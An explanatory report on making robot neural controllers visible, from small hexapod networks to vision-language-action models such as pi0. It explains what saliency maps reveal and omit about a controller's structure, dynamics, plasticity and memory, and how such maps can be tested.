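# Showing the whole neural network that controls a robot

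## What is inside a robot's neural controller

A neural controller, also called a policy in the robotics literature, is a neural network that turns a robot's observations into commands for its motors. Controllers range from networks of a dozen artificial neurons that make a six-legged machine walk to networks with billions of adjustable numbers that fold laundry. Weber and Wermter (2020) point out in *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* that most techniques for explaining deep networks try to identify the parts of the input that mattered. A typical result is a saliency map, a heatmap over the camera image, which doesn't show the network between the image and the motors. Showing that network means showing which units connect to which, how activity moves through them, how the connections change and what the network retains.

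### The loop from sensors to motors and back

A controller works in a loop. Sensors record joint angles, forces or a camera image, the network computes a command, and the motors move the body. The body changes the world, and the sensors record again. Control is closed-loop when new observations correct the robot's course at every step, and open-loop when the robot carries out a plan without them. The same network activity produces one motion on a hard floor and another on a soft one, so a recording of the network is of limited use without a recording of the body alongside it.

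There is usually another stage between the network and the motors. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, describe it for robot arms. In nearly all the work they survey, the network outputs a position, either joint angles or a pose for the gripper, 5 to 50 times a second. A servo at each joint, running at up to 1,000 times a second, compares that target with the joint's actual position and velocity and converts the error into torque, using fixed multipliers called gains. An even faster loop sets the current in the motor. The network does not represent any of this, and a target that was right under one set of gains can be wrong under another. Some failures therefore begin in these later stages and will not show up in a drawing of the network.

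Many robots run the control loop on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that splits the software into separate programs called nodes. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. For example, a camera node can publish images on one topic, while the controller node reads them and publishes joint targets on another.

### One neuron, one update

In a small controller a single line of arithmetic describes every neuron. Srisuchinnawong, Homchanthanakul and Manoonpong (2021), in *NeuroVis*, a tool that draws such controllers while they run, write it as

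a_i[t+1] = f( Σ_j w_ji[t] · a_j[t] + b[t] )

Here a_i[t] is the activity of neuron i at timestep t, a single number, and w_ji[t] is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The sum runs over every neuron that connects to i, which may include i itself. The bias b[t] is added to the sum whatever the inputs are; it belongs to neuron i, although the formula prints it without an index. The activation function f transforms the result nonlinearly. A common choice, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The weight also has a time index because in some controllers it changes while the robot walks.

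Two neurons are enough to get a rhythm out of this rule. In one of the authors' examples the neurons C1 and C2 follow

C1[t+1] = tanh(1.000 · C1[t] + 0.049 · C2[t])

C2[t+1] = tanh(−0.049 · C1[t] + 1.000 · C2[t])

Each neuron feeds back into itself with a weight of 1.000, so it roughly keeps its value from one step to the next. When C2 is high, it slowly raises C1. Once C1 is high, it lowers C2, and once C2 is negative, it lowers C1. The pair oscillates for as long as the program runs, without any sensor input, and a full cycle takes about 128 updates (2π divided by 0.049). Biologists call such circuits central pattern generators, and animals have them in the spinal cord for walking.

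### Four ingredients, in a robot that walks

Srisuchinnawong and colleagues divide a controller into four ingredients: structure, dynamics, plasticity and memory. Their largest example, a network of 150 neurons and 200 connections that controls a hexapod (a six-legged robot), contains all four.

A controller's structure is its units and the connections between them. In the hexapod, a two-neuron rhythm generator feeds a chain of neurons called a delay line, and the chain feeds the motor neurons that lift the legs. A signal takes time to travel down the chain, so the wiring implies that the legs will lift in some order.

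The order in which the legs lift depends on the network's dynamics, the way activity changes and spreads over time. When the rhythm is slow, one ripple of activity runs along the delay line and the robot lifts one leg at a time. A faster rhythm puts two ripples on the line, and the legs lift in pairs. With three ripples, the robot walks in a tripod gait, with three legs up and three down. The wiring diagram is the same for all three gaits, so it can't show which one the robot will use.

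Plasticity is change in the connection weights as the robot learns or adapts. When a front leg hits an obstacle, a signal travels along a second chain towards the middle and hind legs to make them swing higher. At first the signal arrives too early. The mismatch strengthens the connections along the chain, which prolongs the signal and delays its arrival, until it arrives at about the moment those legs reach the obstacle.

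The network stores long-term memory in its weights, since the connections strengthened during the lesson stay that way afterward. It holds short-term memory in its activity. For each leg, the hexapod's network receives the difference between expected and actual foot contact and uses it to set how far the leg stretches. If this input drops out for a moment, recurrent connections, which loop back, keep the output neuron's activity at nearly the same level. On a soft floor, the input pattern changes and the neuron settles at a new level, which sets a new leg length.

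Structure, dynamics, plasticity and memory overlap. Plasticity produces long-term memory, and short-term memory is a kind of dynamics. The list is still useful for checking a picture of a network, because a still diagram can show the structure correctly and omit the other three.

### A controller with billions of weights

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are at the other end of the scale. These large networks take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, although a newer group with fewer than one billion runs on consumer graphics cards. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the company Physical Intelligence with 3.3 billion parameters, more than 16 million for every connection in the hexapod's network.

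π0 converts all its input into a sequence of tokens. Each token represents a piece of text, a patch of an image, the robot's joint angles or one future action. Inside the network, each token is a list of numbers, which 18 layers update in turn. The list a layer produces for a token is called an activation, and it is the counterpart of a single neuron's activity in the hexapod.

The controller has two sets of weights. The larger set, the backbone, processes images and text. It started out as PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text from the web. The smaller set, the action expert, processes joint angles and actions. It has 300 million parameters, which started from random values. Its lists are 1,024 numbers long, compared with 2,048 in the backbone.

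In each layer, attention first gives every token a weighted mix of the other tokens' lists. A feed-forward block then transforms each list separately, using weighted sums followed by a nonlinear function, much like the update rule above. Attention has no counterpart in the hexapod. The network recalculates how much each token takes from the others for every new input, so the strength of these links varies from image to image while the stored weights stay the same. A diagram that shows attention as lines of varying thickness should explain this, because readers may otherwise mistake the variation for learning.

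The backbone and the action expert interact only through attention, and information flows only from the backbone to the action expert. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) states that in the successor model, action tokens can attend to image and text tokens, but not the reverse. The successor also writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", before it computes any movement. People can read this text, but it is an output of the network and does not reveal the computation that produced it.

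To produce a movement, π0 starts with random noise in place of 50 future actions. The action expert computes a correction and the program adds a tenth of it. After ten rounds, the noise has become a usable sequence, which roboticists call an action chunk. The whole computation takes 73 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. On most of their robots, Black and colleagues execute 25 of the 50 actions, which takes half a second, before running the model again. The network receives no new camera images during that half-second, so the controller runs open-loop and only the lower-level servos respond to a bump.

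The action expert alone generates about 9 million numbers for each chunk, counting a single list per action token per layer (50 tokens × 1,024 numbers × 18 layers × 10 rounds). The hexapod's controller generates 150 per timestep.

Some VLAs have no action expert. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model in which a vision encoder turns the image into patches and a small projector converts these into the input format of the language model Llama 2. The language model then outputs the action as if it were text. The range of each of the seven action dimensions is divided into 256 bins, which are represented by tokens that replace the 256 least used in the vocabulary. *ROCKET* (2026) reports that the language model has 32 layers, which process lists of 4,096 numbers. Goals and movements pass through the same weights, so a developer cannot look for them in separate parts of the network.

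### How the ingredients carry over

A VLA's structure is easy to describe, but it is impossible to draw every connection. The practical units to show are layers, tokens and blocks of weights, or the features found by a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained on the first one's activations. The network's activity changes from layer to layer, over the ten rounds of correction, and from one chunk of actions to the next.

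Most VLAs have little or no short-term memory. Kadam and Parsa found that most receive only the current time step. OpenVLA, for example, receives a single image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Anything such a controller needs to know about the past must be visible in the current scene. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) points out that two moments can look identical but call for different actions, for example when the task depends on how many times the robot has already done something. Training can't solve this problem for a model that receives only the current view, so *SimpleMemVLA* feeds in the video history itself, using about 5,600 tokens for 60 seconds. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) instead carries a set of learned memory vectors forward from frame to frame, which is closer to how the hexapod's recurrent neurons work. Both designs therefore have short-term memory that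 can be recorded.

The weights of a deployed VLA are normally fixed, and Zhang and Deng write that learning stops on the day of deployment. The weights change earlier, during fine-tuning, when developers train a general model further on their own robot and tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) compares a variant of π0 before and after fine-tuning on a robot dataset called DROID. It translates the output vectors of feed-forward neurons into the tokens each vector favours. The most significant shifts were almost all in action tokens, while common words from the task instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent. Plasticity in a VLA is therefore usually shown by comparing two saved versions of the model, rather than by filming the robot as it walks, as was done for the hexapod.

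Some controllers, however, change their weights while the robot is running, and several examples appeared in 2026. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward for task progress to adjust the controller during deployment. *PredVLA* (2026) describes another system, RoboTTT, in which a set of "fast weights" changes as the robot acts. A recording of such a model has to include its weights during the run as well as its activations. *StellaVLA* (2026) distinguishes between adaptation that happens because a robot's parameters change and adaptation that happens because a fixed model receives extra context, such as an earlier demonstration. Both look like learning from the outside, but this report calls the first plasticity and the second memory.

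### Why developers want to look inside

A conventional robot arm comes with equations. For an arm with two links moving in a plane, the horizontal position of the gripper is

x = l1 · cos(θ1) + l2 · cos(θ1 + θ2)

where l1 and l2 are the lengths of the links and θ1 and θ2 the joint angles. If the gripper stops two centimetres short, an engineer can measure the links, check the angle sensors and find the wrong number. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, make this contrast their starting point: the kinematic and control models of traditional robotics can be inspected by construction, whereas with a failing VLA there is no principled way to find the reason beyond observing its behaviour. Häon and colleagues likewise judge that methods for interpreting VLAs fall far short of classical robotics.

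This comparison makes the older machines look a little better than they are, because their equations describe how an arm moves but not what a basket looks like. Weber and Wermter grant that symbolic planners are explainable by nature, but add that such methods largely fail at efficient perception, which is why robots have neural networks. Some of the newest systems are still partly readable. Kadam and Parsa note that Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced in October 2026, controls robot arms by writing and running code, and an engineer can at least read that code.

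Observing a VLA's behaviour means running rollouts, which are complete attempts at a task, on a real robot or in simulation. The most widely reported test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO* (2023) defines three suites of ten tasks, each varying the spatial layout, the objects or the goal while holding other things steady, and a fourth suite of 100 mixed tasks. VLA studies commonly use the first three suites and ten long tasks from the fourth.

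Several models now score 97 or 98% on LIBERO, but these scores reveal little about how the models succeed. Kadam and Parsa cite a modified version of the benchmark in which OpenVLA and π0, both above 90% on the standard tasks, fell to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. Grant and colleagues describe a similar failure. Their fine-tuned VLA put a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, but when they shifted the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. The robot may have failed to locate the basket, or it may have repeated a movement tied to the basket's old position, and a video of the rollout would look the same in either case.

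## What a saliency map leaves out

Developers often start with a saliency map of the camera image when they investigate a failure like the misplaced soup can. The map gives each part of the input a score, which software can compute from gradients, from attention weights, or by covering up parts of the input. Each method has its own weaknesses, but all three share a limit that better computation can't remove. They score only the input, and a network can turn the same input into the same command in many different ways.

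### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input number changes slightly. To make a gradient map, a program runs the controller on a recorded observation and picks one output number to explain. It then applies the chain rule backwards through the network, which gives the derivative of that number with respect to every pixel in a single pass. It takes the absolute value of each derivative, merges the colour channels and lays the result over the image. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value.

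Picking one number to differentiate is harder for a robot than for an image classifier, which has a score for "cat", because a VLA outputs a chunk of actions. *STAR* (2026) averages the actions in the chunk and measures the average along its own direction, holding that direction fixed during differentiation. *See like a Robot* (2026) uses the predicted motion of the robot's hand over the next 25 steps. The choice can change the map, because the pixels that affect how far the arm reaches may differ from those that affect when the gripper closes.

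Gradients also fail where the output has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, yet it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. A motor command at its limit behaves the same way. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

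IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which accounts for the whole change. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Computing 20 to 300 gradients usually approximates the integral well enough.

A saliency map that scores inputs against a baseline depends on which baseline is chosen. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function x1 · x2 at the point (1, 1). Measured from (0, 0), each input gets a score of one half. Measured from (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1. Both results are correct, because they measure different changes. Likewise, a robot's view of a cup on a table can produce one map when compared with a black image and another when compared with the same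 table without the cup.

### Covering up parts of the input

The covering method needs no derivatives. A program replaces one patch of the image with grey, black or a blur, runs the controller again and measures how much the command changes. It repeats this for every patch, then colours each patch by the size of the change. A 16 × 16 grid takes 257 runs of the network, including one on the untouched image. *VLA-Trace* (2026) covers whole regions instead: the target objects, the gripper, the robot's body or the background.

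A covered image can look unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the output may drop for that reason alone. Covering one patch at a time also misses redundant information. If an overhead camera and a wrist camera both show the cup, covering it in only one view may change the output very little, and the map will make the cup look unimportant.

### Attention weights

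A VLA already computes attention weights when it runs, so reading them out takes little extra computation. The simplest map averages the weights from action tokens to image tokens across action tokens and layers, then displays the averages on the grid of image patches.

Raw attention weights measure how much one token takes from another, but not whether the result affected the action. Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026), in *GRAF-VLA*, therefore combine them with gradients. They work with Evo-1, a small VLA that refines a chunk of 50 actions over 32 rounds, much as π0 does over ten. Their program sums the squares of the decoder's outputs over all 32 rounds and runs one backward pass. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient and discards negative products. It then merges the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step within a layer), merges the layers with more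 weight on later ones, and averages over the rounds and the 50 actions. It does much the same for the layers that process the image and instruction, then combines the two sets of scores, giving the second set a weight of 0.9. This produces a 16 × 16 grid for each camera, which the program stretches to the size of the image.

For every attention head, the action decoder computes about 13 million weights per chunk (8 layers × 32 rounds × 50 actions × 1,025 context tokens), but the finished map has only 256 scores per camera. A reader can't tell from it whether the faucet handle mattered in the first round or the last, or in which layer.

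The location of a score can also mislead. Agrawal and colleagues found bright spots in image corners that were irrelevant to the task. They attributed these to vision transformers' known tendency to store information about the whole image in patches with little content of their own. A bright corner may therefore mean that the network used that patch's token for storage, and the pixels there may not matter at all.

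Attention also doesn't cover every route through a network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network with attention, an input can also affect the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state. In the *STAR* experiments, the actions came to depend more on the target object without any visible shift in attention.

### Two controllers with the same map

Suppose the saliency map is perfect. Two controllers each have two sensor inputs (x1 and x2), two hidden neurons (h1 and h2), and one motor command, u = h1 + h2.

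Controller A: h1 = 2·x1, h2 = x2

Controller B: h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x1

Both networks compute u = 2·x1 + x2, so they give the same command and have the same gradient, (2, 1), for every input. The table compares them at x = (1, 3).

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of h1, h2 | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Command u | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient on x1, x2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Drop in u after setting x1 or x2 to zero | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
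| Command if h1 fails | 3 | 1 |
| Command if h2 fails | 2 | 4 |

The gradient map ranks x1 first and the covering map ranks x2 first, because the first measures the effect of changing an input slightly and the second measures the effect of removing it. Both maps are correct, but neither distinguishes controller A from controller B. But if h1 stops working, A loses two fifths of its command and B loses four fifths. A repair that halves the strength of the connection from h2 to the motor also affects them differently, making A less sensitive to x2 and B less sensitive to x1.

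Gradient methods are designed to ignore differences in how networks compute the same outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical scores, a rule they call implementation invariance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that scores must "ignore all aspects of specific implementation". *Explaining Explanations* (2020) defends the rule by arguing that scores should reflect the model's decisions and not unimportant details of its structure, and notes that equivalent networks may differ greatly in their first layer, as A and B do. The rule is reasonable for someone who wants to know which pixels mattered, but someone who has to repair the network needs the details it excludes.

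Some methods can give different scores for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Attention weights can differ between such networks because they are internal quantities, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair for which two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, produce different scores. Different scores show that the networks differ internally, but they are assigned to the inputs and don't identify what the internal difference is.

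Gradients can distinguish the two controllers when they are used to score parts of the network. Sarpong and Commey describe conductance, which applies the integral above to hidden neurons instead of inputs. With a baseline of zero, it gives h1 and h2 scores of 2 and 3 in controller A, and 4 and 1 in controller B.

Trained networks differ in the same way as the toy examples A and B. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started with a network that draws a skull. The network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. It receives a pixel's coordinates and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. They then took a second network with the same architecture but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew an effectively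 identical skull.

The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers, and adjusting a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any one weight distorts the picture incoherently. The printed sweeps of single weights are hand-picked, but the complete set is also published.

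In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (Yamaguti and Nakamura, 2026), 20 networks of 100 neurons each learned to switch between four rhythms on command, a task closer to walking than drawing a skull is. Some switches brought in different neurons, some shifted the average activity of the whole network, and some changed the neurons' timing relative to one another. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied from one training run to the next. Training rewarded only the right frequency band, so the 20 networks' outputs were similar but not identical. The study is therefore weaker evidence than the skull that networks with the same output can work differently inside, but it is a better guide to what happens when a developer retrains a controller and gets the same score.

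Biologists encountered the problem earlier. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004) reported virtually indistinguishable activity from widely different combinations of connection strengths and neuron properties. *Rhythmic circuit function* followed up by taking 100 models of a related circuit, with different parameters but similar outputs, and testing how each withstood changes to those parameters, which is the same kind of test as disabling h1.

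### A command whose cause has passed

Memory causes a different difficulty. Take a controller with one neuron, m, which keeps nine tenths of its activity at each step and adds the current input:

m[t+1] = 0.9·m[t] + x[t], u[t] = m[t]

The neuron starts at zero, and the sensor sends a single pulse, x[0] = 1, followed by zeros. The command u[t] is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 at t = 1 to 4. The motor is still turning at t = 4, but the gradient of u[4] with respect to the current input x[4] is exactly zero, because x[4] can't affect the command before t = 5. Covering the current input doesn't change u[4] either, so the saliency map is correctly blank.

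A similar problem occurs in VLAs without memory. While π0 executes a chunk of actions open-loop, a saliency map over the newest camera frame would not explain the robot's movements, because the model computed those actions from an earlier frame.

Taking gradients back through time can identify the earlier input that caused a command. The derivatives of u[4] with respect to x[3], x[2], x[1] and x[0] are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The largest is for x[3], when nothing happened, but multiplying each derivative by its input leaves only the pulse at x[0], with a score of 0.729, which is the entire command. The developer needs a recording that reaches back far enough, and the information must have travelled through the network. If the robot instead kept the information by moving its arm and later seeing the arm in its new place, the chain of derivatives breaks at the motors, unless a simulator can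 supply the missing ones.

Even then, the result shows when the cause occurred but not where the controller held it in the meantime. Suppose two neurons, p and q, replace m. Each keeps nine tenths of its activity and receives half of every input, and u = p + q. For every sequence of inputs, the commands and all the gradients through time are the same as before. But resetting m to zero at t = 3 removes the command at t = 4, whereas resetting only p leaves half of it, 0.3645. Trained networks also vary in how they hold information. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) describes networks with identical training settings and similar performance that carried a stimulus across a delay with qualitatively different activity.

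### What a map can show of each ingredient

A saliency map can hint at a network's structure. If an input scores zero in every situation, there may be no working path from it to the motors. Sundararajan and colleagues found such a hint in a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a target. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to suspect a fault, but they had to inspect the architecture to learn that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

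A series of saliency maps shows how the controller's dependence on its inputs changes during a task. When Evo-1 turned a faucet in simulation, Agrawal and colleagues saw weak scores near the faucet at first, then strong scores on the gripper and handle, which later faded towards the arm. The most influential word changed from "faucet" to "clockwise". The maps show these changes at the input, but not the activity that passes from layer to layer inside the network.

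Activity that the network generates by itself doesn't appear on an input map. The two-neuron rhythm generator from the previous section runs without sensors, so there is no input to highlight. By contrast, the simulated six-legged robot in *Decentralized control of insect walking* (Schilling and Cruse, 2020) walks without relying on central pattern generators, using sensor signals and what the paper calls the "loop through the world". An input map would be informative here, since the sensors should score highly in this controller and hardly at all in a free-running rhythm generator.

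A saliency map shows plasticity only when it changes how the output depends on the inputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows saliency maps over the course of training, and cites earlier work in which agents learning Atari games came to rely on roughly the parts of the screen that people look at. Maps made before and after training can show such a shift, but they can't show which connections changed, and they can miss a change altogether. Turning controller A into controller B alters all four weights between the inputs and the hidden neurons, but the gradient stays at (2, 1).

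Saliency maps computed over time show short-term memory as a dependence on past inputs, but they don't show where the network stores it. Long-term memory is even harder to show, because a map of one moment doesn't separate what the robot learned yesterday from what it learned in its first week of training.

### Critical states and simpler copies

Like a saliency map, a critical-state summary leaves out the network. It picks out the moments when the robot estimates that departing from the controller's chosen action would reduce its reward the most. For a robot assembling a chair, that might be the moment of inserting a leg. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) note in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* that too many states overload the viewer, while too few may not represent what the robot has learned. However many states are shown, the viewer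 sees only situations and actions, not how the network gets from one to the other.

The other approach fits a simpler model to the controller's behaviour. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 34 works that do this, half of them with decision trees. A tree is easy to read, but Habibian and colleagues point out that the original network may have captured more complex behaviour, and Srisuchinnawong and colleagues warn that a transparent clone can differ from the network it imitates. Even a perfect copy would be incomplete. The formula 2·x1 + x2 reproduces both A and B exactly, but it can't be used to predict what happens when h1 fails. This objection doesn't apply if the robot runs the copy instead of the original, because the copy is then the controller.

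### What input maps are good for

Many questions about a robot are really questions about its inputs. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a robot that handles glassware and has a high success rate in training. It might be locating the glass or relying on a support fixture that always stood next to it. The success rate would be the same either way, but a developer can use a saliency map to tell the two cases apart without knowing the network's wiring. In one of their simulated tasks, the instruction was to put the bowl on the plate. The word "bowl" scored highly, but in both camera views most of the score at the start was on a bottle. This doesn't prove the controller confused the two, but it gives the developer an easy test, which is to remove the bottle and run the task again.

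*See like a Robot* pairs a saliency map with a follow-up test. Its controller receives a colour image and, for each pixel, the position of that point in space. The gradients for the positions were concentrated on the target object, while those for the colours were more spread out. Removing the position data for the target and the robot, while keeping the colours, cut success on eight pick-and-place tasks from 52.9% to 42.1%. The controller evidently used this data, although removing it lowered the success rate by only about a fifth. Because the test removed the data for the target and the robot together, it can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

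A map could also narrow down the cause of the soup can failure if it is accurate, which has to be tested separately. If the basket's score is close to zero, the robot is probably repeating a movement it learned for the old position. If the score is high, the image of the basket did influence the movement, and the developer has to look for the mistake further inside the network or in the servos.

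## Testing a saliency map on a robot controller

A developer who plans to move a camera or retrain a model because of a heatmap needs to know whether the heatmap correctly shows which inputs the network relies on. There is usually no correct map to compare it with, so developers test it indirectly, by changing the network, the scene or the image and checking whether the map and the robot respond as they should. The easiest of these tests doesn't require a robot.

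### Randomising the weights

A saliency map that explains a network should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one by one from output to input and recomputed the map at each stage. In a separate test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

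Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map for a trained network and a random one. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using the network. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were random.

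That mixed result shows that the outcome depends heavily on how a program processes the map. Many heatmaps display absolute values, which hides the changes in sign. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites later work in which integrated gradients passes the test when the signs are kept.

The test's result also depends on the task. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only thing in the picture, so even a random network's map may highlight it, and the map will then look like the trained network's whatever the saliency method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this problem. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted both photographs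 for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods. For a robot, a cluttered table is a better test scene than a single object, which has the same problem as the digit.

Binder and colleagues object that a method producing pure noise would score very well on the randomisation test. Low similarity between two maps counts as a good result, and a common similarity measure is close to its minimum when the maps have nothing in common. They also found that guided backpropagation did badly on randomisation but clearly beat the gradient methods when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest.

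Randomising the upper layers leaves part of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the pattern on a tablecloth, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a correct map leaves the tablecloth dark before and after. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, preserve even more. In an image classifier with skip connections, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained correlated. The transformers in VLAs also have skip connections, so a developer should first confirm that randomising the layers changed the robot's command. If it did, and the signed map of a cluttered scene still looks the same, the method is unfit for debugging. If the map changes, this shows only that it depends on the weights in some way.

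### Changing the object

A map that passes this test still has to be interpreted, and researchers seldom test their interpretations. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps of agents playing Atari games. Forty of them explained what an agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

In their own experiments, they moved objects within the game instead of editing pixels, because a grey square over the ball would produce a screen that the game could never draw. They did this with ToyBox, a version of the Atari games with adjustable internal state, and let the game draw the new screen. They also stated each claim in a fixed form: these objects are salient, so the agent has learned this representation, which leads to this behaviour.

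In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Saliency maps often light up around a gap, or tunnel, in the wall, and a popular interpretation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the wall sideways, which should have moved the bright area along with the tunnel. The brightness faded when the bricks moved left and grew when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the pattern. The map evidently depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The agent may still aim at tunnels in a way that the map doesn't reflect, because in this test they measured the map and not the paddle.

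In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, so the score did matter, as the map suggested. But the score's saliency followed nearly the same course as before under all four changes. Its small variations correlated only weakly with the loss of reward (0.04 to 0.27), so the map could not be used to predict which change would do the most harm.

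A third claim drawn from the maps, that enemies become more salient as they approach the player, failed outright. When Atrey and colleagues moved each of the five enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and saliency was between −0.06 and 0.04. They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting what to test but can't explain behaviour on their own.

The same test is easy to run on an arm. The experimenter moves the basket, in the simulator or by hand, and records both the commands and the map. If the controller has short-term memory, earlier changes to the scene affect its later activity. Restarting the controller from the same recorded state before each trial prevents this.

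### What a score implies about nearby inputs

Moving the basket answers one question, but the map may not be a reliable guide to others. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large family of methods, one cannot safely infer from a positive score that more of the input would increase the command, or from a score of zero that changing the input would have no effect.

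The methods in this family are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if each input gets the score that its own function would get alone whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

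With a single input, completeness alone fixes the score. Take a baseline of 0, a current input of x = 1, and three controllers:

| Controller | Command u | Score at x = 1 | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | x | 1 | u rises |
| E | 3x up to x = 0.5, then 2 − x | 1 | u falls |
| F | 2x up to x = 0.5, then 1 | 1 | u stays the same |

The score depends only on the two endpoints, so it can't distinguish the three controllers, even though their gradients at x = 1 are different (1, −1 and 0). Bilodeau and colleagues show more generally that for any behaviour near the current input and any score, some network has both. Someone who has only the scores therefore has no guarantee of predicting that behaviour better than a coin toss would.

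The theorem has two conditions. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood, as a black image normally does. The type of network must also be flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way farther away, which is true of ordinary neural networks but not of a purely linear model. The theorem doesn't cover raw attention weights, because they are not complete, but that doesn't make them reliable.

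The result also describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels in small pictures, so they are only a rough guide to maps of whole objects on a table. Gradients are guaranteed to work for sufficiently small changes, but moving a basket five centimetres is probably too large a change.

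Their advice is to define the question exactly and then run the model on changed inputs. To find out whether one input affects the output, the chance of detecting an effect in n runs is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L·δ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is the range over which the input varies, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten inputs that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for just over 90%. At π0's 73 milliseconds per run, that would take 24 minutes for one observation. Nobody knows L for a VLA, so these figures are only a guide, but they show why a narrow question is so much cheaper to answer than a broad one.

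### Random masks on a VLA

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, build a map directly from such runs. For each of 100 random masks, their program blurs a set of patches in π0.5's three camera images, runs the model and records the squared change in the action. A patch's Interventional Significance Score is, in effect, the average change over the runs that blurred it. One mask can cover an object in several camera views at once, so redundant views are less of a problem than when patches are covered one at a time. Each map takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary run of the model, so the method suits recordings better than live use.

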